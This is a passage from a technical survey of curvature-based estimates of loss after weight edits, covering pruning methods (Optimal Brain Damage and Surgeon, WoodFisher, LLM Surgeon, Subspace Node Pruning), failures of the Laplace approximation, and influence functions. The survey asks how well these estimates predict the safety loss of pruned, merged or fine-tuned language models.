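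- Training has converged, so the gradient is zero and gᵀΔ drops out.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so the remainder drops out.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian drop out.

This leaves ½ Σ hₖₖΔₖ², where hₖₖ is the curvature for weight k. Deletion means Δₖ = −θₖ, so the saliency is

sₖ = ½ hₖₖθₖ²

A weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of 0.00125. A weight of 0.05 with curvature 10 has a saliency of 0.0125, so deleting it is predicted to increase the loss ten times as much, although the weight is ten times smaller. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it would wrongly delete the second weight before the first.

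Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 free weights and about 9,300 training examples. They deleted weights in order of saliency and plotted the predicted loss (the sum of the saliencies) alongside the measured loss. The two curves agreed well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then the measured loss rose above the prediction. They attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which matter more as the number of deletions grows (800 deleted weights form about 320,000 pairs), and to higher-order terms, which matter more once the procedure reaches the larger weights.

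Pruning probably adds to the shortfall by removing the weights with the lowest estimated effect on loss, which include many whose estimates are too low by chance. Suppose removing any one of 1,000 weights would raise the loss by 1, but the estimates are 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the rest. Deleting the 500 with the lowest estimates gives a predicted rise of 250 and a realized rise of 500, even if the weights don't interact. A developer who picks the merge with the lowest predicted safety loss from a long list risks underestimating the loss for the same reason.

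### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal assumption and let the remaining weights adjust to each deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the Δ that minimizes ½ ΔᵀHΔ while setting weight q to zero, which means Δ_q = −θ_q. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the quantity to minimize is

½ ΔᵀHΔ + λ(Δ_q + θ_q)

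Setting its derivative to zero gives Δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then fixes λ at θ_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, and substituting this back gives the best update and its cost:

Δ = −(θ_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and L_q = θ_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq and the cost is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage.

The two-weight matrix used earlier, [[4, 3.8], [3.8, 4]], shows how much the adjustment can reduce the loss increase. Let both weights be 0.1. Deleting the first with no adjustment raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the other weight by 0.095, and the loss then rises by only 0.00195. The increase is smaller because the output depends mainly on the sum of the two weights, which falls only from 0.2 to 0.195.

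Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions between weights in every problem they tried. In one, they trained a nine-weight network on XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the others, and the network had zero error without retraining.

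Their procedure deletes a single weight, updates the rest, recomputes H⁻¹ and repeats. Each step is therefore small, and the method never has to add up outdated estimates of the loss increase. Repeating this billions of times for a language model is infeasible, so later methods score every weight once and then delete a large batch.

### Costs that do not add up

Adding up the estimates for single weights can greatly understate the loss increase from deleting several weights at once. In the two-weight example, deleting either weight alone raises the estimated loss by only 0.00195, because the other weight can be adjusted to compensate. The two estimates sum to 0.0039. If both weights are deleted, neither can compensate for the other, and the quadratic estimate of the increase is 0.078, which is 20 times the sum. Optimal Brain Damage predicts 0.04, about half the quadratic estimate, so it is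 more accurate for the pair even though it is less accurate for a single weight.

Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, show that the predicted loss increases from deleting each of two weights add up only if the entry of H⁻¹ that links the weights is zero. Otherwise, predicting the combined increase requires solving a system of equations for the whole set of deleted weights, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially. They call the exact problem intractable and, like most others, rank the weights by their individual predicted increases and delete those with the smallest.

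Singh and Alistarh's method, WoodFisher, builds the inverse of a damped empirical Fisher matrix one gradient at a time. They also report one of the better results for the quadratic estimate. They pruned three layers of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 weights, separately to 50%, and in all three cases the predicted loss stayed close to the measured loss along the pruning direction.

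Some of this agreement may depend on the damping. Singh and Alistarh note that changing the damping makes the estimate more or less conservative, so the predicted loss depends partly on that choice. In another small network, they found that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian had a similar structure but different scales. The difference in scale doesn't affect how weights are ranked, but it does distort a loss predicted in nats.

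Other WoodFisher experiments show that accounting for interactions between weights improves pruning. On ResNet-20, accuracy after pruning improved steadily as the blocks of the curvature matrix grew from 20 weights to whole layers. The diagonal approximation, which ignores these interactions, did worse than magnitude pruning once more than 30% of the weights were removed, even though it used 16,000 samples and WoodFisher performed well with 1,000.

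Using sampled outputs instead of fixed ones made little difference to which weights should be removed. In ResNet-50, a larger classifier, replacing the correct labels with one sampled output per image changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at every pruning level from 20% to 80%. This suggests that the estimates rank weights similarly with either kind of output, but it doesn't show whether they accurately predict the size of the loss increase.

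### Smaller steps

The quadratic formula holds only near the original weights, and setting 95% of them to zero moves the network far from that point. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* tested how much smaller steps help, using three image classifiers with five random seeds each. It removed 98.85% of the weights from a fully connected network with 260,000 weights, and 95.6% from both VGG11, which has 9.7 million, and an 18-layer residual network.

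Optimal Brain Damage usually computes the saliencies once and deletes all the selected weights together, with no penalty on large steps. Run this way, it diverged on all five seeds. Deleting the weights in up to 140 rounds and recomputing the saliencies each round greatly reduced the change in loss. A penalty on deleting large weights also helped, especially in the two larger networks. The method needed roughly ten times as many rounds when they were equal in size as when they shrank with the network.

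The table shows the change in training loss, in nats, right after pruning in 140 rounds, averaged over the seeds. Each method's figure uses the penalty that worked best for that method.

| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | First-order score | Diagonal quadratic with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

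The first-order score, the absolute value of the gradient times the weight, came close to the full quadratic score on all three networks even though it uses no curvature. One reason may be that the quadratic score used only diagonal curvature, which omits interactions between weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a better curvature matrix would have performed.

First-order scores don't always work for safety estimates. The KL divergence from the original model has zero gradient at the original weights, so a first-order score would predict no increase in divergence from deleting any weight. The score becomes informative only after the first round of pruning has changed the weights.

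The results are also old and come from image classifiers pruned far more heavily than anyone would prune a language model that has to keep working. They show which criterion keeps the loss lowest, but don't compare the predicted loss with the realized loss. They do isolate the effect of step size well, because the network, the score and the final number of deleted weights stay the same while the number of pruning rounds changes.

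### Keeping the gradient

Optimal Brain Damage did worse than the two scores that use the gradient on two of the three networks. It assumes that the network has converged to a minimum, which is no longer true after the first round of pruning. According to an appendix to the paper, Optimal Brain Damage with the Gauss-Newton matrix and no gradient term minimizes the KL divergence from the current network's outputs, rather than the change in loss on the correct labels. Anyone who estimates safety loss must make the same choice between measuring divergence from a model and measuring loss on reference answers. The choice hardly mattered on VGG11 but mattered a good deal on the other two networks.

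Singh and Alistarh repeated the Optimal Brain Surgeon derivation but kept the gradient term, and called the result WoodTaylor. The gradient adds a term to the best update, −H⁻¹g, which is a Newton training step. They tested the method on a small digit classifier after two epochs of training, when the gradient was still large. Pruning up to about 90% of the weights at once left the classifier about 5% more accurate than before. The added training step is the likely reason, since deleting weights seldom improves accuracy by itself.

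WoodTaylor could also beat WoodFisher on a fully trained ResNet-20, because the gradient was not exactly zero. Checking the gradient takes little compute, so an auditor who uses a loss on reference answers has little excuse for assuming it is zero.

### Loss after retraining

Developers often retrain a network after pruning it, and the loss right after pruning is a poor predictor of the final result. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* retrained every pruned network with its original settings. The rank correlation between the change in loss at pruning and the increase in validation error after retraining was 0.67 for the fully connected network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. A search over retraining settings gave similar results.

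In the two larger networks, the quadratic score's advantage over magnitude pruning vanished after one epoch of retraining. At their best settings, all the methods then came within 0.3 percentage points of the unpruned network's error. This left little difference to predict, which may explain part of the low correlation. Even a perfect score would have described the network before retraining, which nobody was going to use, so the failure doesn't come from any of the three assumptions behind the saliency. A safety estimate for a pruned model likewise describes the wrong version of the model if the developer plans to fine-tune it before release.

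### LLM Surgeon

van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, brought Optimal Brain Surgeon to language models with up to 13 billion weights. They mostly remove whole rows and columns of weight matrices, since this directly shrinks the matrices and saves computation. A column holds all the weights that read one input to a layer, and a row holds all those that produce one output.

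The method uses K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, computed on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia articles. As before, A is the average product of a layer's inputs and S that of its output gradients. The cost of removing column c is

L_c = θ_cᵀSθ_c/(2[A⁻¹]_cc)

where θ_c is the column of weights. This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon cost for a whole column at once. The factor 1/[A⁻¹]_cc measures the part of input c that a linear combination of the other inputs can't reproduce. If another input carries nearly the same signal, that part is small and the column looks cheap to remove. The formula for rows swaps the roles of A and S.

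LLM Surgeon then removes the rows and columns across the whole model whose removal is predicted to increase the loss least, computes one joint update for the remaining weights, and estimates the curvature again. It takes 40 rounds, or "shots", to remove half of the weights. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues justify the rounds on the grounds that the Taylor expansion becomes unreliable for larger weight changes. Their joint update accounts for interactions between removals, but they choose what to remove as if each removal affected the loss independently.

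They measure the outcome as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out Wikipedia text. When they pruned in one round instead of many, using curvature could give far worse results than not using it. They scored individual weights with K-FAC and removed the 20% with the lowest predicted effect on loss all at once, without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. Perplexity rose from 12.47 to 130,220 for OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, and from 10.86 to 39,928 for the larger OPT-6.7B. Removing the same share of weights by magnitude, without curvature, gave 13.18 and 11.26.

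The same single-round score worked well on OPT-125M, the smallest model in the family, where removing half the weights raised perplexity only from 27.65 to 34.43. Success on a small model therefore did not indicate that the score would work on a larger one with the same design.

The size of the step is the likely cause. Pruning with a K-FAC score and no compensating updates also removed 20% of OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B as whole rows and columns, which is normally harder than removing individual weights. The pruning was spread over 16 rounds and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 12.47 for OPT-2.7B and 11.28 for OPT-6.7B. However, the experiment doesn't report predicted losses, so it can't show how far off the estimate was.

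### Counting correlated units together

*Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) plots predicted against realized loss for a language model. Its method uses the same K-FAC curvature, removal order and compensation as LLM Surgeon. It differs only in how it adds up the predicted loss from each removal, so the comparison isolates that assumption.

A unit here is one input to a weight matrix. Subspace Node Pruning orders a layer's units from most to least important and removes them starting with the least important. It estimates the loss from removing each unit by counting only the activity that the units ahead of it can't reproduce. If two units carry nearly the same signal, LLM Surgeon estimates a low loss for both, since each can replace the other. Subspace Node Pruning estimates a low loss for the first one removed but counts the whole signal for the second, because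 the first is no longer there to replace it.

Within a layer, the new costs add up exactly to what K-FAC predicts for the whole batch. Because K-FAC is itself an approximation, experiments are needed to show how well these costs match the actual loss. Offergeld and colleagues pruned the weight matrices of OPT-125M in a single round and plotted the results separately for the six matrices in each of its 12 blocks. LLM Surgeon's prediction and the version that accounts for correlated units agreed for the first few units removed. As more units were removed, LLM Surgeon's prediction diverged from the true loss, while the other stayed close. In the middle block, LLM Surgeon underestimated the loss at high levels of pruning in five of the six matrices.

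The two predictions differ only in the independence assumption, so this is fairly direct evidence that the assumption causes much of the error. The result is also mildly encouraging for K-FAC, which predicted roughly the right size of loss without that assumption. However, the paper shows only curves, with no average error, and the researchers tested their own method on one small model.

They also pruned the whole model in different numbers of rounds. The table shows the realized rise in loss for OPT-125M, in nats per token, converted from their perplexities.

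| Weights removed | Rounds | LLM Surgeon | Subspace Node Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 1 | 4.80 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1 | 5.04 | 3.04 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

When 30% is pruned in one round, accounting for correlations between units reduces the rise in loss from 4.80 nats to 0.69. At 50%, the loss still rises by 3.04 nats, and pruning over 40 rounds reduces that to 0.57. Most of the damage at 50% must therefore have another source, such as interactions between layers or a loss that is no longer quadratic over so large a change. Smaller rounds help with both because each starts from a fresh estimate of the curvature. With 40 rounds, accounting for correlations makes little difference to the result.

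The single-round failure was worse in a larger model. When Offergeld and colleagues used LLM Surgeon to remove 10% of the weights of LLaMA-2 7B in one round, the model's perplexity rose from 5.12 to 7,237. With Subspace Node Pruning, it rose to 5.89. They ran LLM Surgeon from its original code and came close to its published 40-round results, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure.

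Given the weight change Δ, an auditor of a fine-tuned model doesn't have to add up separate estimates, because ½ ΔᵀFΔ already includes every interaction in the curvature matrix F. The error from ignoring interactions returns if the auditor uses a diagonal matrix or adds separate estimates for changes to different layers. It also returns if a developer estimates the safety loss of two edits separately and then makes both. The auditor can't split the change into smaller rounds unless the developer saved intermediate checkpoints.

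### From Wikipedia text to refusals

These language model results all concern loss on general text, not refusals. Even on general text, the loss depends heavily on which data is used to compute the curvature. When Van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed half the weights of OPT-125M using curvature from English text, the model's perplexity on French rose from 22.54 to 172.9. When they used French text for the curvature, it rose only to 28.44. English and French presumably share more of a model's weights than encyclopedia articles and refusals do, though nobody measured that here. A curvature matrix computed on Wikipedia gives little reason to expect that pruning will preserve a model's refusals.

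General text also suits the empirical Fisher, because pretraining fits a language model's output distribution to such text. A chat model's refusals may match the reference answers much less closely, so K-FAC's predictions, which were fairly accurate for OPT-125M on general text, might be less accurate on refusal data.

A rise in general loss can also reduce some abilities while barely affecting others. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 13B with 10% and 30% of the weights removed. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, was 75.5% with 10% removed and 54.4% with 30% removed. Accuracy on COPA, a multiple-choice test about causes and effects, was 92% and 91%. Someone who knew only the average loss could not have told which score would fall more.

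## What failures of the Laplace approximation show about large weight changes

The Laplace approximation tests the quadratic estimate on random weight changes, whereas pruning tests it on changes chosen for their low predicted increase in loss. The random changes are largest in the directions where the loss has the least curvature. They often ruin the network's performance, even though the quadratic estimate predicts that they should barely affect it.

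The Laplace approximation comes from Bayesian statistics, not safety research. Training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the data about as well and give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers use these differences to measure how uncertain a network is. They can't list every plausible set of weights, so they approximate them with a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights.

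### How far the samples move

Bayes' rule makes the probability of a set of weights proportional to exp(−total training loss), multiplied by a prior, which says how plausible the weights were before any data. The usual prior is a Gaussian around zero with precision α, where precision means one divided by the variance. It has the same effect as weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, give the standard derivation. They expand the total loss, including the penalty, to second order around the trained weights, where the gradient is zero. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, and with N training examples and average curvature F, its covariance is

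Σ = (NF + αI)⁻¹

Researchers nearly always use the Gauss-Newton matrix for F, or an approximation to it such as K-FAC. To make a prediction, they draw several sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each, and average the resulting probabilities.

The variance along a direction with curvature λ is 1/(Nλ + α). The table shows the typical move for N = 50,000 examples and α = 5, which corresponds to a weight decay of 0.0001.

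| Curvature λ | Typical move | Predicted rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.000010 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.0000099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.0000050 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the flattest directions, only the prior limits how far the weights move. A move of 0.45 is large for a neural network, since one common initialization gives the weights of a layer with 576 inputs a standard deviation of about 0.06.

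### The predicted rise

Adding up the last column over all directions gives the quadratic estimate for an average sample:

average of ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σⱼ λⱼ/(Nλⱼ + α) = (1/2N) Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + α/N)

The last sum is the effective dimension from the discussion of random projection, here with damping α/N. Statisticians also call it the effective number of parameters. Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data determine it and nearly 0 if only the prior does. The average loss per example should therefore rise by the effective number of parameters divided by 2N. With 10,000 effective parameters and 50,000 examples, the predicted rise is 0.1 nats, which lowers the probability of a correct answer by about 10%.

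The effective number of parameters can't exceed the number of weights, so we can put a ceiling on the predicted rise in loss without computing the curvature. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trained a network with 44,000 weights on the MNIST handwritten digits. If they used all 60,000 training images, the predicted rise is at most 44,000/120,000, or 0.37 nats. Their sampled networks had a test loss of 3.8 nats and got 14.6% of the digits right. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would give a loss of 2.3 nats and 10% accuracy. Little of the 3.8 nats can come from the trained network's own loss, because networks of this kind usually have a loss well below 0.1 on MNIST.

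The ceiling applies to training loss, while the 3.8 nats was measured on test images, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The comparison also slightly favors the formula, because the 3.8 nats is the loss of an averaged prediction, which is never higher than the average loss of the individual networks. A typical single sample was therefore probably worse.

### The same Gaussian in a linearized network

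A sampled network could fail because the curvature matrix is wrong, so that the Gaussian is too wide in directions that matter. It could also fail because the quadratic formula doesn't hold over so long a move, even with the right matrix. Researchers separated the two by changing how they compute the predictions. Instead of running the real network with the sampled weights, they run a linearized one:

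f_lin(θ + Δ) = f(θ) + JΔ

where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at θ. This network is still as complicated as before in its inputs, but its outputs change in a straight line as the weights move.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared sampling in the real network with using a linearized version. They used small regression problems and networks with one or two layers of 50 units. On a one-dimensional problem, sampling in the real network fit so poorly that its error bars would have filled the whole graph, so they left it out. The linearized version was confident near the data and less confident between clusters of data, as was a slow sampling method that doesn't assume a Gaussian. The linearized version also did much better than sampling in the real network on a set of standard regression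 datasets. Foong and colleagues found this surprising because linearization adds another approximation. They used only smooth tanh units with the Laplace methods because linearization ran into problems with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explains the result and extends it to classification. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs, so it is the exact curvature for the linearized network. The Gaussian built from it therefore describes plausible weights for the linearized network, but many of these may be implausible for the real one. The table gives some of the paper's test losses, in nats.

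| Dataset | Curvature matrix | Trained network | Sampled, real network | Sampled, linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Full Gauss-Newton | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 |
| Satellite | Full Gauss-Newton | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 |
| Digits | Full Gauss-Newton | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Fashion-MNIST | K-FAC | 0.258 | 0.942 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10 | K-FAC | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the trained network classified 80.92% of images correctly. The linearized version classified 81.37% correctly, and the real network with sampled weights classified 21.74% correctly.

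The linearized network's success means that the sampled weight changes have only a small first-order effect on the outputs. If the Gaussian were simply too wide in sensitive directions, JΔ would be large and the linearized network would fail too. The damage must therefore come from the higher-order terms, which the quadratic estimate leaves out. K-FAC can't be the sole cause either, because the networks in the first three rows were small enough to use the full Gauss-Newton matrix. The matrix does contribute some error, since even the linearized network lost 0.16 nats on the digits data, compared with 0.78 for the real network.

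The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the loss. In the linearized network, random weight changes raise each output score as often as they lower it, so the average over many samples tends to give the trained network's answer even when individual samples are poor. Widely scattered scores would move the averaged probabilities closer to an even split and raise the loss, but on CIFAR-10 the loss barely changed.

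Immer and colleagues also chose the prior precision separately for each method, so the two Gaussians in the same row may differ in width. This means the results for sampling come from the best setting they tried. In a further comparison, the linearized version did better than sampling at every prior precision.

A toy network with two weights, which outputs 5 tanh(wx + b), shows how the Laplace approximation can fail. The data fit an upward step, so any plausible slope w is positive. But the approximation is a symmetric Gaussian, and when the data leave the slope uncertain, it spreads past zero to negative slopes. A network sampled from that region steps downwards and gets nearly every prediction wrong. The linearized network never reverses in this way, because it only extends the trend it had at the trained weights.

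### Damping and shorter moves

The sampled method had looked much better a few years earlier. In *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) built the Gaussian from K-FAC and ran the real network with sampled weights. The network didn't collapse, and they reported better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data than with dropout or a diagonal approximation.

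Immer and colleagues traced this to damping. Let a and s be eigenvalues of a layer's two K-FAC factors, scaled to cover the whole dataset. The precision along the matching direction should be as + α. To keep the result in Kronecker form, Ritter and colleagues used

(a + √α)(s + √α) = as + √α(a + s) + α

The extra term √α(a + s) can be very large in directions where the measured curvature is zero. With a = 10,000, s = 0 and α = 1, the precision should be 1, but the damped formula gives 10,001, which shrinks the typical move along that direction from 1 to 0.01. Even without linearization, networks sampled with this damping classified 80.78% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost as many as the trained network.

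So the sampled method works again when something prevents large weight changes, including changes in directions that looked flat. Damping similarly limits weight changes in optimization. According to *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), damping should be just large enough to keep the quadratic model a trustworthy approximation of the loss. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) adds that stronger damping may help with directions whose curvature the approximation underestimates.

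With damping, the Gaussian no longer matches the measured curvature. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) found that damping made results significantly worse when the Laplace approximation was used to choose settings during training, and advises against it for that use.

### Why flat directions do not stay flat

Roy and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Large networks have many more weights than the data can determine, so many different settings of the weights give the same outputs on the training data. These settings form a curved surface. The flat directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix are tangent to this surface at the trained weights, so a long enough straight move along one of them leaves the surface.

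Their simplest network has two weights and computes w₁ × ReLU(w₂x). Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes nothing. Take x = 1, a target of 1, and both weights equal to 1, so that the network fits perfectly. The output depends on the weights through their product, and to first order, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount t has no effect. The quadratic estimate for this change is zero at any distance. The actual output is

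(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t²

and with half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½t⁴. At t = 0.1 that is 0.00005, which hardly matters. At t = 1 it is 0.5, and the network outputs zero. To keep the output at 1, the weights would have to follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1, for example to 2 and 0.5.

A better matrix wouldn't help in this case, because the curvature changes as the weights move. The fit is perfect, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian, and both give the exact curvature at the starting point. But by t = 0.5 the direction is no longer flat, and a small further step changes the output to first order.

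The example also shows that a single weight can have low curvature only because of how the weights are scaled. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the curvature for w₁ falls from 1 to 0.01 and the curvature for w₂ rises from 1 to 100. The quadratic estimate corrects for this if it includes how far the weight moves. Raising w₁ by 10% gives an estimated loss increase of ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 in the first version and ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 in the second. Ranking weights by curvature alone does not correct for scale. The Laplace Gaussian also differs between the two versions, and Roy and colleagues note that this can make the method unstable in practice.

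They tested their explanation with a third sampling method, which takes many small random steps, recomputes the curvature after each one, and moves only in directions where the curvature is not zero. The table shows test accuracy for the 44,000-weight network on the first two datasets and for a 270,000-weight residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Sampled, real network | Sampled, linearized network | Small steps, real network |
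|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The small-step method runs the real network, so its result shows that a network can tolerate random weight changes if they avoid the flat directions and the curvature stays up to date. The method does both at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. Sampling did less badly on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a large prior precision there to get meaningful samples.

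They also found that sampling fits better with more training data and the same number of weights. More data leave fewer flat directions, as their explanation requires. But more data also narrow the Gaussian in every direction that has curvature, so this finding alone wouldn't confirm their explanation.

### Versions that work

Daxberger and colleagues argue that the Laplace approximation's poor reputation comes from misconceptions. In their experiments, it was competitive with more popular uncertainty methods and used less compute. But they acknowledge that plain sampling can perform poorly with Gauss-Newton or Fisher curvature. The versions they recommend all avoid making large weight changes in a nonlinear network.

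One option is to tune the prior precision α, for example on held-out data. A higher α shortens the moves in flat directions, but Roy and colleagues point out that a high enough value also shrinks the predicted uncertainty to almost zero, which defeats the purpose of the method.

Another approach is to apply the Gaussian only to the last layer, which is the default in the software that Daxberger and colleagues released. A network's outputs are exactly linear in its last layer's weights, so linearizing changes nothing. But this treats the weights in all the earlier layers as certain. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) instead picks a small subset of weights from anywhere in the network, fixes the rest, and linearizes.

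Restricting the weights in this way biases the predictive variance downward. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that every such subset gives an average predictive variance no higher than that of the full linearized method, and that adding weights to the subset never lowers it. A fixed weight can't compensate for changes in the others, which can reduce their variance. Suppose the precision matrix for two weights is [[4, 3.8], [3.8, 4]] and the output equals the first weight. The output's variance is 2.56 if both weights can vary but only 0.25 if the second is fixed.

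The theorem compares the subset with the full linearized method, not the real network. Raha and colleagues state that the Laplace approximation describes only the neighborhood of the trained weights. It becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, but they know of no general guarantee beyond such special cases, which they attribute partly to flat directions.

Linearizing the whole network keeps all the weights and has scaled the furthest. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, without assuming that any of the weights vary independently. To choose settings such as the prior precision, he first had to resolve conflicts between the method and ordinary training practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the gradient reaches zero.

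Linearization is reasonable for uncertainty estimates because nobody has to deploy the sampled weights, so it doesn't matter that they would ruin the real network. But a developer who fine-tunes, prunes or merges a model does deploy the new weights, and users get answers from the real network, not its linearization. Edits confined to the last layer come closest to being an exception. The raw scores are linear in that layer's weights, so only their conversion into probabilities can make the quadratic formula inaccurate.

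### Edits in low-curvature directions

When a weight edit lies in directions where the curvature of a safety loss is close to zero, the Laplace results support calling it safe only if the edit is small. A quadratic estimate of zero stays zero when the edit becomes ten or a hundred times larger, so developers can't use it to find where the edit stops being safe.

In a model with 8 billion weights, an empirical Fisher built from one gradient for each of 100 refusals is flat in nearly every direction. Many of those directions may look flat only because the 100 prompts didn't test them.

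A developer can check the estimate with little compute by evaluating the model partway along the edit. If the quadratic formula holds, the KL divergence from the original model at the halfway point is a quarter of its value at the end. In the two-weight example, the loss at the halfway point is a sixteenth of the final loss, a clear sign that higher-order terms dominate. Running this check on a few edits would give the developer some idea of how far to trust the estimate before using it to screen thousands of others.

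The Laplace results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights far enough to cause the same failure. A Laplace sample moves them in every flat direction at once. For a network with 270,000 weights and a typical move of 0.45 in nearly all directions, the total distance is about 230. If the trained weights have a typical size of 0.06, the trained weight vector has a length of only about 31, so the added noise is more than seven times as long. Fine-tuning usually moves the weight vector by a small fraction of its length, and LoRA restricts the change to a low-rank update. Heavy pruning comes closer to the distance that a Laplace sample moves.

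Fine-tuning updates aren't random, and training can push them towards sensitive directions, so a small update may do more harm than a random change of the same size. The sampling experiments also used small networks, mostly image classifiers and networks for tabular data. None of them sampled a language model's weights from a Laplace approximation and counted how often the resulting models refused requests.

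## What failures of influence functions show and do not show

The Laplace approximation inverts a curvature matrix to set the size of random weight changes. Influence functions invert the same matrix to predict how the weights would change if a developer removed an example from the training data and retrained the model. In deep networks, these predictions often disagree with the results of retraining. The quadratic estimate uses the curvature matrix without inverting it, so how far this disagreement counts against the estimate depends on its source.

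### From a removed example to a changed output

Suppose training on N examples has reached the weights that minimize the average loss. Write H for the Hessian of that average and g for the gradient of the loss on one example. Removing the example takes 1/N of its loss out of the average, and the weights shift by Δ to a new minimum, where the gradient is again zero. For a small shift, the gradient of the original average grows from zero to HΔ, and removing the example subtracts about g/N from it. Therefore

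HΔ − g/N = 0, so Δ = (1/N) H⁻¹g

A second step converts the weight change into a change in output. If v is the gradient of the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, that quantity changes by about

vᵀΔ = (1/N) vᵀH⁻¹g

Along a direction with curvature c, the predicted weight change is the example's slope divided by Nc, where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and a slope of 1, the change is 0.00001 where the curvature is 100 and 0.1 where the curvature is 0.01. Flat directions therefore account for most of the predicted weight change.

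A model with one weight, θ, illustrates both steps. It is fitted to ten measurements with an average of 5, and its loss on a measurement x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is 5 and the curvature is 1. One measurement is 14. The slope of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine measurements average 4, so the true change is −1. The formula underestimates the change because it ignores the tenth of the curvature that is removed with the measurement. On a test measurement of 6, the slope is −1, so the predicted rise in loss is 0.9, but the loss actually rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. Most of this shortfall arises because the last step uses the slope of the test loss and ignores its curvature.

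An influence function thus divides by curvature to predict a weight change and then uses a slope to predict the outcome, which makes it a forecast in the sense used earlier. The quadratic estimate can serve as an audit because it starts from a known weight change and multiplies by curvature to predict the outcome.

The formula is attractive because it saves compute. A researcher multiplies v by H⁻¹ once for each test example, and then each training example needs only one dot product instead of a training run. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. *Steering by Influence* notes that modern networks meet neither condition, so H can have zero or negative eigenvalues and the formula is then undefined. To fix this, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G and add damping λ, which gives Δ = (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹g.

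### Poor agreement with retraining

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang reported that influence function estimates agreed well with the results of retraining for an image classifier with 2,600 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether this agreement holds for other networks.

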